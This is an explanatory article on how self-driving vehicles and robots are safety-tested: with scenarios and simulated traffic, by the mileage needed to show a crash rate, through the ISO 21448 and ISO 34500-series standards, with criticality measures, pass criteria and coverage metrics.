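# Scenario-Based and Continuous-Environment Testing of Self-Driving Vehicles and Robots

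## What these tests are for and why road mileage is not enough

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving without a human driver, including monitoring the road, planning manoeuvres, steering, braking and signalling. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all of this, to Level 5, where the system can drive wherever a person could. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means that nobody on board has to be ready to take over, but the system works only within stated limits.

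Those limits make up the operational design domain (ODD). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) includes limits on place, time, environment and the vehicle's own state, such as its speed. A robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, by day or night, at up to 70 km/h and without snow. Any safety claim applies to one system in one ODD, so a good record in Phoenix is weak evidence that the same system would be safe in a Boston winter.

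The system under test is the machine being evaluated, such as a car or a warehouse robot. Outside testers often have to treat it as a black box, controlling its surroundings and watching what it does without seeing how it decides.

One way to test a self-driving vehicle is with scenarios. A scenario is a short, bounded course of events with a stated road, actors and starting conditions. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) describes three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in from the left". A logical scenario gives ranges for the parameters, such as a gap of 5 to 40 metres and a cutting-in car that is up to 10 metres per second slower. A concrete scenario fixes every value, for instance a gap of 12 metres and a speed difference of 6 metres per second.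 A concrete scenario with a pass/fail criterion is a test case.

The alternative is a continuous environment, a simulated world full of road users who react to one another, in which the system completes whole trips. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a scenario as largely a smaller, simpler version of such an environment. An environment covers more space and time and has more road users, and scenarios arise within it without anyone scripting them.

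In a scripted cut-in, the other car cuts in whatever the ADS did beforehand, so the test covers only the ADS's reaction. In a continuous environment, the ADS's earlier driving also affects whether the cut-in happens. A system that lingers in its neighbours' blind spots will meet more cut-ins than one that drops back. An ADS may also brake so hard for one car that the car behind runs into it, which a scenario with only two cars cannot show. Liu and colleagues use both examples to argue for testing in whole traffic as well as in single scenarios.

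In a naturalistic environment, simulated road users behave as people do, and ordinary and dangerous events occur as often as on real roads. Because dangerous events are rare, the simulator spends most of its computing time on uneventful driving. In a naturalistic and adversarial environment, selected road users make dangerous moves more often than people would, and testers reweight the results to correct for the increased frequency (importance sampling).

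### The four areas of ISO 21448

Much of the vocabulary of this kind of testing comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a dead sensor or a software error. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without such a fault, because the designers left something out of the specification or because the car's perception or planning is not good enough. A weakness of this kind does no harm until some circumstance on the road sets it off, which ISO calls a triggering condition. In one of ISO's examples, a car on a highway brakes because its poor classification leads it to mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle.

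The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they make the system behave dangerously, which gives four areas.

Area 1 contains scenarios that are known and safe. For example, the car ahead slows gently on a dry road in daylight, and the ADS slows behind it, as it has in every earlier test. Testing confirms this behaviour, and repeating the tests after a software change checks that it still holds.

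Area 2 contains scenarios that are known to be unsafe. For example, a certain overhead sign, in low sun, makes the car brake when nothing is in its way. Tests measure how often this happens and how hard the car brakes. The engineers then change the system, or restrict where and when it may drive, until the risk is acceptable.

Area 3 contains scenarios that are unknown and unsafe. For example, a car might enter a closed street because the specification omitted the uncommon sign marking the closure. Testers search for such scenarios so that they can find them before passengers encounter them.

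Area 4 contains scenarios that are unknown and safe. For example, a horse-drawn cart pulls out of a farm track, a case no developer listed, and the ADS would wait for it. Nothing needs repair, but nobody can tell whether the scenario belongs in area 4 or area 3 until someone tests it.

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes identifying a hazard as moving a case from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it as moving the case to area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) shows the first move with a simulated robot. A language-model system wrote obstacle layouts, and some of those that exposed failures had dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point. The researchers logged these layouts as known unsafe scenarios, which developers can feed back into the robot's training. Part of the result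 depends on the researchers' assumption that a robot that ran out of time was unsafe, because a stuck robot may oscillate and hit something.

The size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm is. The standard warns about this, and *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) repeats the warning. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the goal as minimising the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, area 3, but a team could remove a thousand rare scenarios from that area and leave one that every car meets weekly. The standard therefore treats the two unsafe areas differently. Developers evaluate the known scenarios one by one, but for the unknown ones they need a statistical argument that the residual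 risk, the harm still expected after testing and repair, is low enough.

New scenarios also keep entering Area 3 as traffic changes. Neurohr and colleagues point to new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules, and people who drive differently once automated cars are on the road. A list of scenarios that was complete when the developers wrote it may therefore have gaps by the time the car goes on sale. ISO 21448 requires a process for monitoring vehicles in use for this reason, according to the summary of the standard in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that the car should also be required to respond with acceptable safety when an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside its ODD.

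### How many miles would be enough

The simplest way to measure how often a car crashes is to drive it and count the crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the American research institute RAND, calculated how many miles this would take. It used human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

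Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, and suppose that it is the same in every mile and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, testers need a clean run so long that a car with rate F would manage it only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

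n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. This is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula for tests with failures, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

The clean run answers a modest question, whether the rate is below a ceiling. Estimating the rate, or showing that it beats the human one, takes far more driving. Only for commoner events do the distances become manageable:

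| What the testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

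The 8.8 billion comes from dividing the number of deaths needed for that precision, (1.96 / 0.2)² or about 96, by the death rate. If the car were only 5% better than human drivers, the 11 billion in the bottom row would become 215 billion.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's model, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for relying on the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above. It also has little force against the larger figures, because Kalra and Paddock use the bell curve only where they expect more than 30 failures, and 96 deaths is well above that.

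Ten years on, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has driven that distance. Its listed driverless mileage for five cities adds up to 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, the total Loupia (2026) also reported in September in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At Waymo's stated pace of over 4 million miles a week, the fleet passed 275 million within days. Waymo's record is strong evidence about serious injury. Over the 271 million miles, the company counts 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction that leaves about three.

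Waymo's mileage is weaker evidence about deaths. The 275-million-mile figure applies only if no deaths occur in those miles, and it uses a national rate for all roads, whereas Waymo's cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads, as Quartz noted in July 2026. The evidence also came late, because Kalra and Paddock asked what test driving could prove before release, and a robotaxi fleet drives most of its miles after release, on roads shared with the public.

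Software updates cause a further difficulty because the formula treats F as a fixed property of one system in one ODD. New software may change F, so the miles already driven may not apply to the updated car. A fleet covering 4 million miles a week would need 69 weeks without an update to collect 275 million miles on one version. With monthly updates, each version would collect about 17 million miles, or about 6% of the miles needed. Comparing versions on the road is no quicker. Kalra and Paddock expect that verifying a change in performance will take many millions of miles, and more as the cars improve.

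Discarding all the miles driven before an update would be too strict, since most updates leave most of the system unchanged. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked the RAND problem with colleagues makes a related objection. Nobody puts a car on the road without grounds for thinking it safe, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to people's prior confidence. Later work by the same group allows for a change in the car or its use. The researcher concedes, though, that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that how much confidence safe driving earns depends heavily on that prior confidence. After an update, then, the old miles count to the extent that the maker can show the new version is no worse. Showing this requires tests that the maker can repeat on every version within days, which road driving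 cannot provide.

### Finding failures and measuring their rate

Testers may want to find as many different failures as possible so that engineers can fix them, or they may want to measure how often the system will fail in use. It is easy to mistake success at one aim for success at the other.

When the aim is to find failures, testers can choose whatever situations they like, preferably the most dangerous ones, because recorded driving contains so little danger. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a dataset of traffic at signalled intersections, describes the great majority of recorded trajectories as safe and compliant, with critical interactions extremely sparse.

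Testers who want to measure a failure rate cannot choose situations so freely. The situations must occur as often in the test as they do on the road, or the testers must know exactly how the frequencies differ. A system's operational profile is the probability distribution of situations it will meet in use, and without it testers cannot convert a count of failures into a rate. Suppose an ADS crashes in 40 of 1,000 simulated cut-ins. If cars meet cut-ins like these once in a million miles, the result implies one such crash every 25 million miles. If they meet them once in 10,000 miles, it implies one every 250,000 miles, a crash rate 100 times higher from the same test result.

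Liu and colleagues build a separate test for each aim. Their Behavioral Competency Test, which resembles a driving examination, runs the car through set scenarios, such as following another car or meeting a cut-in, at several levels of difficulty and records whether each case ends in a crash. They deliberately do not sample the cases by how often they occur, and they do not compute a crash rate from them. The result is a certificate, with a stated level of confidence, that the car can handle that kind of situation. Their Driving Intelligence Test puts the car in simulated traffic and estimates the crash rate. It can also reveal failures that nobody had thought of, so the aims overlap in practice. Engineers can use a list of these unexpected crashes to fix the car, but a regulator who wants to compare the car with human drivers needs the estimated rate.

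Testers can also look for failures in the wrong places. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Testing only unusual events would miss most of these crashes.

### Three measures of a near miss

A test that ends without a collision is still informative, because a car that stops about ten centimetres from a pedestrian has done worse than one that stops five metres away. Criticality measures quantify how close a situation came to a collision. Three of them are used throughout the field.

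Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before impact if all road users keep their current speed and course. For two road users in line, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just avoid the impact. For a stationary obstacle, it is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, so testers can calculate it only after the second has arrived.

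If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 25 metres ahead, the time to collision (TTC) is 25 / 10 = 2.5 seconds. If the car brakes immediately, the required deceleration is 10² / (2 × 25) = 2 metres per second squared, which is mild braking. If the car does not brake and the pedestrian leaves the lane after 1.5 seconds, the car reaches the spot one second later, so the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.0 second.

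The measures can differ on how dangerous a situation is. If the speed and distance both double, to 20 metres per second and 50 metres, TTC is still 2.5 seconds, but the car now has to brake twice as hard, at 4 metres per second squared. TTC uses few parameters, so it is quick to compute but leaves out many other factors. Neurohr and colleagues think a single measure is unlikely to capture every kind of danger and recommend using several together. Each measure also needs a threshold beyond which a situation counts as critical. One proposal they describe is to have people label recorded situations as critical or not, and to fit the thresholds to those labels.

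## How a set of test scenarios is built

Engineers usually describe a test scenario in words first, then turn it into a file that a simulator can run. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels of description because engineers need different descriptions at different stages. Functional scenarios use plain language, which works best for experts looking for hazards. Logical scenarios give the measurable ranges that technical requirements need, and concrete scenarios give the exact values that a test bench needs.

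One example, with illustrative numbers, can serve for every stage. Its functional scenario is a single sentence: an automated car drives along a city street, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and walks across the car's lane. Experts can vary the scenario by swapping in words from an agreed vocabulary, such as "cyclist" for "pedestrian" or "bus" for "van".

### Describing the street in six layers

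The sentence doesn't describe most of the street. Engineers fill in the rest using the six-layer model, which began in highway research. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to cities.

| Layer | What belongs in it | In the van example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, road surface, markings, signs, traffic lights | A straight street with a 50 km/h limit |
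| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, street lamps, guardrails | Houses and street lamps |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, covered markings | None |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, people and animals, moving or not | The car, the pedestrian and the van |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy roads | Daylight, dry road |
| 6. Digital information | Current state of traffic lights, messages between vehicles | None |

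The van belongs in layer 4 because it could drive off, even though it stands still throughout. A standing tree belongs in layer 2, a falling one in layer 4, and one lying across the road in layer 3. Such rules help two teams describe the same street in the same way. They also let testers leave out what a test does not need. For example, a test of planning software can omit the houses and the weather, which mainly affect the sensors.

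Testers work out whether the van blocks the view of the pedestrian from the positions of the car, the van and the pedestrian. No layer records this, because it depends on where the observer is. An ADS that keeps further away from the van sees the pedestrian sooner, so its own driving changes how hard the test is.

### From constraints to exact values

Some engineers write an abstract scenario between the functional and logical levels, which states in formal logic what must happen and leaves the rest open. In the van example, the constraints might be that the pedestrian starts out of the car's sight and later enters the lane while the car is still approaching. Any sequence of events that meets these constraints fits the scenario, including one in which the pedestrian hesitates halfway.

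*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) defines the levels mathematically. A concrete scenario is a function from time to scenes, where a scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it. A logical scenario is a function that maps each choice of parameter values to a concrete scenario.

Abstract and logical scenarios have different drawbacks. Suppose the pedestrian can either walk on or pause at each of ten moments, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible courses. An abstract scenario can cover them all with one rule written in logic, but a logical scenario needs parameters for all ten choices. However, a computer can draw thousands of cases from a logical scenario's ranges in seconds. To draw a case from an abstract scenario, it has to solve a system of constraints, and for some logics no algorithm can always tell whether a solution exists. Abstract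 scenarios are better suited to checking whether a recorded drive contains a given situation.

Here is the van example as a logical scenario, with two test cases drawn from it:

| | Range in the logical scenario | 30 km/h test | 50 km/h test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed when the pedestrian comes into view | 20–50 km/h | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Distance from the car to the pedestrian's crossing line | 8–40 m | 20 m | 20 m |
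| Sideways distance from the pedestrian to the car's path | 0.5–1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Walking speed | 0.8–2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Dry | Dry |
| Pass criterion | – | No contact | Any impact is slower than 48 km/h |

If the car is 1.8 metres wide, the pedestrian is in its path from 1.0 to 2.8 seconds after coming into view. A car that never brakes arrives after 2.4 seconds in the 30 km/h test and 1.4 seconds in the 50 km/h test, so it hits the pedestrian in both. The 48 km/h in the last row comes from a model of a human driver, which is explained below.

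Trying ten values in each of the four numerical ranges, on both surfaces, would produce 20,000 concrete scenarios from one sentence. The system may still fail at values between those tested.

### Where scenarios and their ranges come from

Parameter ranges chosen without data can easily miss the values found in real traffic. *SceML* (2021), which presents a graphical language for writing scenarios, includes a small example in which a cyclist crosses in front of a turning car at 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second, slower than most people walk.

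In an expert hazard analysis, engineers go through the situations a car will meet, ask what could go wrong in each, and rate the severity, the exposure and how well people could control the outcome. They can think of dangers that nobody has recorded, but they also overlook things, and Neurohr and colleagues (2020) add that experts cannot work through every combination. For example, a team might list vans, low sun and pale clothing but never consider the three together.

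Crash records show what has hurt people, and often how badly, so they are a good check on a scenario list made by other means. *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), from the Japanese carmakers' association JAMA, compares its scenarios with crash data from Germany, the United States and Japan. But crash records leave out near misses, and because they mostly describe human drivers' crashes, they contain little about mistakes that only a machine makes, such as braking for a misread sign.

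Recorded traffic provides many examples of ordinary behaviour and shows how often each situation occurs. It contains few dangerous events, and recordings from one city may not represent another. In the van example, a car's own sensors also record nothing of the pedestrian until the pedestrian comes into view, but a drone overhead could record the whole approach.

Testers can use the rules of the road to write a scenario for every sign, right of way and type of crossing. But the rules describe what people should do, so they are a poor source for what happens when people break them. For example, they don't include the share of pedestrians who step out without looking.

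Combining these sources helps because they have different gaps. Experts can name the types of scenario, recordings can supply the ranges and frequencies, and crash records can reveal types that the experts forgot. Even so, combining them doesn't prove that the list is complete. The next section covers how testers measure completeness.

### Fitting distributions to recordings

The Dutch research organisation TNO builds its StreetWise scenario database from recorded driving, as De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues describe in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Software tags events in the data, such as a car braking or changing lanes, and uses the tags to find whole scenarios. It then measures each scenario's parameters and estimates how likely each value is.

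For the van, this would mean finding every recorded case of a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle and noting the car's speed, the distance and so on. One way to turn the measurements into a distribution is to assume a shape, such as the bell curve, and calculate its mean and spread. Another is kernel density estimation, which places a small bump over each of the n recorded values and averages the bumps:

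f(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ)

Here K is the bump and xᵢ is a recorded value. Narrow bumps mostly reproduce the recordings, while wide ones assign probability to speeds that nobody drove. Both methods are least reliable at the extremes, where there are few recordings but many of the dangerous cases.

If testers fit each parameter separately and then sample the parameters as though they were independent, some of the resulting cases make no sense. In an example from Menzel and colleagues, a car follows a truck, so the truck must be ahead. Independent draws would sometimes put the truck behind the car.

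Other sampled cases are possible but appear far too often in the tests. Suppose that 20 of 100 recorded cars pass the van at over 45 km/h, and 20 of 100 pass very close to it, but only one does both, because drivers slow down in tight spaces. Independent sampling multiplies 0.2 by 0.2 and produces the combination in 4% of tests, four times the recorded rate. This raises the estimated crash rate, and engineers may spend months on a case that hardly ever occurs.

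Sampling each parameter independently can also make dangerous combinations too rare in the test set. If the road is wet in 10% of recordings and the pedestrian runs in 10%, but both happen in 4% because people run to get out of the rain, independent sampling produces both in only 1% of scenarios.

The remedy is to fit a joint distribution to all the related parameters, which takes more data as their number grows, and to add rules that exclude impossible cases. The original definition of a logical scenario allows correlations and rules. But Neurohr and colleagues found that practitioners had not adopted relations between parameters, such as one car being slower than another, and that the standard scenario format therefore left them out.

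### PEGASUS and the ISO standards

Much of this method comes from PEGASUS, a German government-funded research project on automated highway driving that ran from 2016 to 2019. Its pipeline has one branch that derives types of scenario and another that derives safety requirements. Testers combine the two into test cases, run them, evaluate the results and use the results to argue that the system is safe. The project also developed the six-layer model from an earlier four-layer version. The successor projects, VVM and SET Level, applied the approach to city driving.

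PEGASUS also helped spread OpenSCENARIO, a file format that describes what road users do during a scenario. ASAM, an industry standards association, now maintains it. *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* (Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues, 2022), a study based on interviews with 13 experts, reports that some interviewees wanted scenarios to run identically in different simulators but found that tools interpret the format differently.

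ISO has published five standards under the title *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, all in their first editions:

- ISO 34501 (October 2022) defines the vocabulary.
- ISO 34502 (November 2022) sets out the process for evaluating safety.
- ISO 34503 (2023) covers how to specify an ODD.
- ISO 34504 (2024) covers how to categorise scenarios.
- ISO 34505 (June 2025) covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases.

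Japan proposed the standard ISO 34502, according to its economy ministry, METI. The standard's process starts with a safety objective and the range of scenarios that the ADS could meet in its ODD. Testers then look for risk factors (conditions that make harm more likely or more severe) and build critical scenarios around them. The standard recommends considering combinations of factors, since snow, poor light and an aggressive cut-in may each be manageable alone but very dangerous together. Finally, testers choose concrete cases and assign each to a simulator, a test track or a public road.

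ISO 34502 applies only to limited-access highways, so it does not cover the pedestrian or the van. JAMA's framework also covers ordinary roads, and its March 2026 version added pedestrian scenarios.

### Which crashes count as failures

No car can avoid every crash, so testers need a way to separate failures of the ADS from crashes that it could not have prevented. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations set the principle in 2019: an automated vehicle should cause no injury or death that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". JAMA turns the two conditions into four groups:

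| | Preventable | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | The ADS must avoid the crash | The ADS should reduce the harm |
| **Not foreseeable** | Makers collect the case and learn from it | Society handles it, for example through insurance |

JAMA evaluates only the foreseeable and preventable group. Everything therefore depends on where testers draw the two lines.

Testers can use recorded traffic to decide what is foreseeable, treating values inside the usual range as foreseeable and rarer ones as not. Applied strictly, this rule can exclude obvious hazards. The logical scenario above stops at a walking speed of 2.0 metres per second, so a child running out at 4 metres per second would count as unforeseeable, even though driving instructors warn learners about this. Testers therefore have to correct the range using crash records and expert judgement.

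ISO 34502 allows testers to use a model of a competent and careful human driver to decide which crashes are preventable. If the model driver would have avoided the crash, the ADS must avoid it too. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, specifies this driver's reaction times and braking. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then increases over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 metres per second squared.

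The regulation's model is for highway situations, but the same arithmetic shows how it would judge the two van tests. At a starting speed of v metres per second, the model driver's stopping distance in metres is

1.15v + (0.6v − 0.46) + (v − 2.28)² / (2 × 7.59),

where the terms cover the delay, the build-up of braking, and full braking. At 30 km/h this comes to 16.5 metres. The pedestrian is 20 metres away, so the model driver stops with 3.5 metres to spare, and an ADS that hits the pedestrian has failed. At 50 km/h the model driver needs 32.7 metres and hits the pedestrian at 48 km/h. By this standard the crash is not preventable, which is why the pass criterion in the table asks only for a slower impact.

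The line is sensitive to its assumptions. At 50 km/h, every tenth of a second of assumed delay moves it by 1.4 metres. It also reflects human limits that a machine may not have. An ADS that started braking after 0.3 seconds, with the same brakes, would hit the pedestrian at about 13 km/h. The difference between 13 and 48 km/h could determine whether the pedestrian survives, yet an evaluation restricted to preventable crashes would not measure it.

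The result also depends on the point in the scenario from which evaluators judge the driving. The 50 km/h crash is unpreventable only if they take the car's speed as given. A careful driver might have slowed to 30 km/h near the van, which would have made the crash preventable. JAMA does not apply uniform tests to this kind of anticipation and regards it as a matter for competition between makers. Its example is a truck ahead with a load that looks likely to fall. If evaluators treated parked vans the same way, an ADS could pass without slowing down for them.

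### Pass criteria and repeated runs

"No contact" is the simplest pass criterion, but it ignores near misses. A threshold on a criticality measure accounts for them. The example lane-keeping tests in ASAM's *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies* require the time to collision to stay at or above 1.0 second.

That threshold would not suit the van. In the 30 km/h test, the competent and careful model driver's time to collision drops to about 0.96 seconds during braking, so that driver would fail despite stopping 3.5 metres short. A threshold that works on a highway can be wrong for a pedestrian at close range, and testers need to check that their criteria are consistent before running thousands of cases.

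In *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2020) propose grading each result as fail, acceptable, fair or good instead of using a single threshold. An acceptable result passes but is recorded as something to improve, and too many acceptable results can make the car fail overall. The maker reports the grades without revealing the detailed data, and an independent assessor repeats some of the tests with the real car.

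A single run may not show whether an ADS meets even a simple criterion. The ADS can respond differently to the same scenario because of sensor noise, the timing of its software or random choices in its planner. If it has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian in each run, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and a set of ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time.

The formula for failure-free road miles also applies to repeated tests if the runs are independent. Ten passes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is below 26%. It takes 59 passes to bring that limit below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%. Running each of the 20,000 van scenarios 59 times would take 1.18 million runs, so testers have to choose which scenarios to repeat. ISO 34502 requires simulators and test tracks to give repeatable results within reasonable tolerances, but the ADS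 itself may still behave differently from run to run.

### Actors that follow a script

A concrete scenario fixes how a test starts, but what happens next depends partly on the ADS. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which turns recorded highway traffic into scenarios for UN Regulation 157, therefore leaves the outcome open. For the same reason, Neurohr and colleagues distinguish a concrete scenario before the run, which gives the starting scene and lets the behaviour models vary, from the events that a run produces.

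The actual run can differ so much from the planned scenario that the intended test never happens. Of the 13 experts whom Beringhoff and colleagues interviewed, 11 raised the difficulty of creating the intended conditions. Testers can ask a human driver for a slightly closer cut-in, but an automated driving system (ADS) makes its own decisions and may avoid the situation they want to create.

If the script makes the pedestrian step out eight seconds after the start, an ADS that approaches slowly will still be far away and will pass the test without doing anything difficult. Making the pedestrian step out when the car is 20 metres away fixes the distance but not the speed, so an ADS that has slowed to 25 km/h is never tested at 50 km/h.

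After the trigger, the scripted pedestrian keeps walking whatever the car does. A real one might see the car and step back, so the script can produce crashes that would not happen on the street. The pedestrian might walk into the side of a car that has already stopped, and the test would count it as a collision. Replayed recordings have the same weakness. If the ADS brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind will drive into it.

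ISO 34505 includes a step for comparing the executed test with the specified one, which helps testers find runs that did not follow the specification. Deciding how to treat those runs is harder, because counting them as passes gives credit for a test that did not take place, but discarding every run in which the ADS slowed down early removes some of its safest driving from the results.

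## How coverage is measured and what it leaves out

Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations, parameter values or behaviours that the tests have exercised. Testers use it to find gaps and to decide when to stop testing. Calculating a percentage requires a finite total, so someone first has to list what to cover. The same driving can score 100% against one list and 26% against another.

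Testing every combination of parameter values quickly becomes impractical. A scenario with ten parameters and five values for each has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shekar and Arab, 2025) reports 20 to 25 seconds of computing for each 30-second scenario in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At that pace, one machine would take six to eight years to run every combination once.

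### Covering pairs instead of everything

Combinatorial testing assumes that most failures depend on only a few parameters at a time. Testers pick a small number t and make sure that every combination of values of any t parameters appears in at least one test. The resulting table, with a row for each test and a column for each parameter, is called a t-way covering array. If each parameter has v values, every set of t columns must contain all vᵗ combinations. For fixed v and t, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, according to *Existence of 3 anti-cocircular truncated Möbius planes* (2025), a mathematical paper on building such tables.

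For pairs (t = 2), any two parameters with five values each have 5 × 5 = 25 combinations. Each test contains only one of them, so at least 25 tests are needed. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, which makes 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values to cover, and each test covers 45 of them. Twenty-five tests would be enough only if no pair of values appeared twice. With five values per parameter, this is possible for at most six parameters, so ten parameters need more tests, usually a few dozen. Programs such as ACTS and PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), generate these sets of tests automatically.

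Going from ten million tests to a few dozen has a cost. Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian only when the road is wet, it is night and the pedestrian is wearing dark clothes. These four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Road | Light | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Pale |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Dark |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Dark |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Pale |

A car can pass every test in a suite with 100% pairwise coverage without ever being tested on a wet road at night with a person in dark clothing. Each pair of these conditions appears in at least one test, but no test combines all three.

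Three-way testing would find this failure. For ten parameters with five values each, it needs at least 125 tests. A pairwise set of 40 tests contains at most 40 of the 125 combinations of any three parameters, so it misses more than two-thirds of them.

*Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) reports that arrays covering four to six parameters at a time can, in some cases, be nearly as effective as exhaustive testing. Six-way coverage of the ten parameters would take at least 15,625 tests, or about four days of computing at CARLA's pace. But the evidence for this effectiveness comes from combinatorial testing in general, much of it on software whose settings have a few distinct values. Speeds and distances are continuous, so an array covers only the values that testers picked. One procedure in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence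 in Automated Driving* (2025) reduces this limitation by covering combinations of intervals, whose boundaries testers still choose, and then drawing exact values within each interval, often according to how common they are in traffic.

### What 100% of the bins establishes

*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a review led by TNO, sorts coverage metrics by whether they give a percentage and whether testers can realistically reach 100%. The number of kilometres driven has no upper limit, so it gives no percentage and there is no 100% to reach. Testers can meet both criteria by dividing each parameter's range into intervals, or bins, and calculating the share of bins that contain at least one test.

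Shekar and Arab's Scenario Coverage Index divides each of five parameters into bins and averages the share of bins tested across the parameters. They used 7 bins for the car's speed, 5 for the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed, 8 for the angle of approach, 9 for the initial distance and 6 for the time of appearance. They ran 1,024 simulations of CARLA's built-in autopilot. Every bin had at least one run, so the index was 1.0, which they describe as 100% coverage of the parameter space.

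The bins make 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, and 1,024 runs can cover at most 6.8% of them. Nine runs could also have scored 100%, because each run fills one bin for every parameter and no parameter has more than nine bins. Covering all pairs of bins would have taken at least 9 × 8 = 72 runs. Covering all four-way combinations would have taken at least 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 runs, about three times as many as the researchers ran.

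They also report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, such as high speed with a short time to collision. This figure is more informative than the index because it counts combinations, though it depends on their definition of critical. The other 13% of the combinations they considered most dangerous were untested even though the index was 100%.

The autopilot collided in 127 of the 1,024 runs. Full coverage is not evidence of safe driving, because it describes what was tested, not how the car performed. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) also reports 100% parameter-space coverage, from 1,880 simulations of emergency manoeuvres. The simulations varied speed, time to collision and road friction at one T-junction. The steering manoeuvres avoided a collision 81% of the time.

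A coverage score does not fall when tests neglect a parameter that nobody listed. Shekar and Arab varied the weather and lighting and found that the car sometimes detected pedestrians late in rain and poor light, but the index's five parameters include neither weather nor lighting. The index would still have been 100% if every run had taken place on a dry, sunny day.

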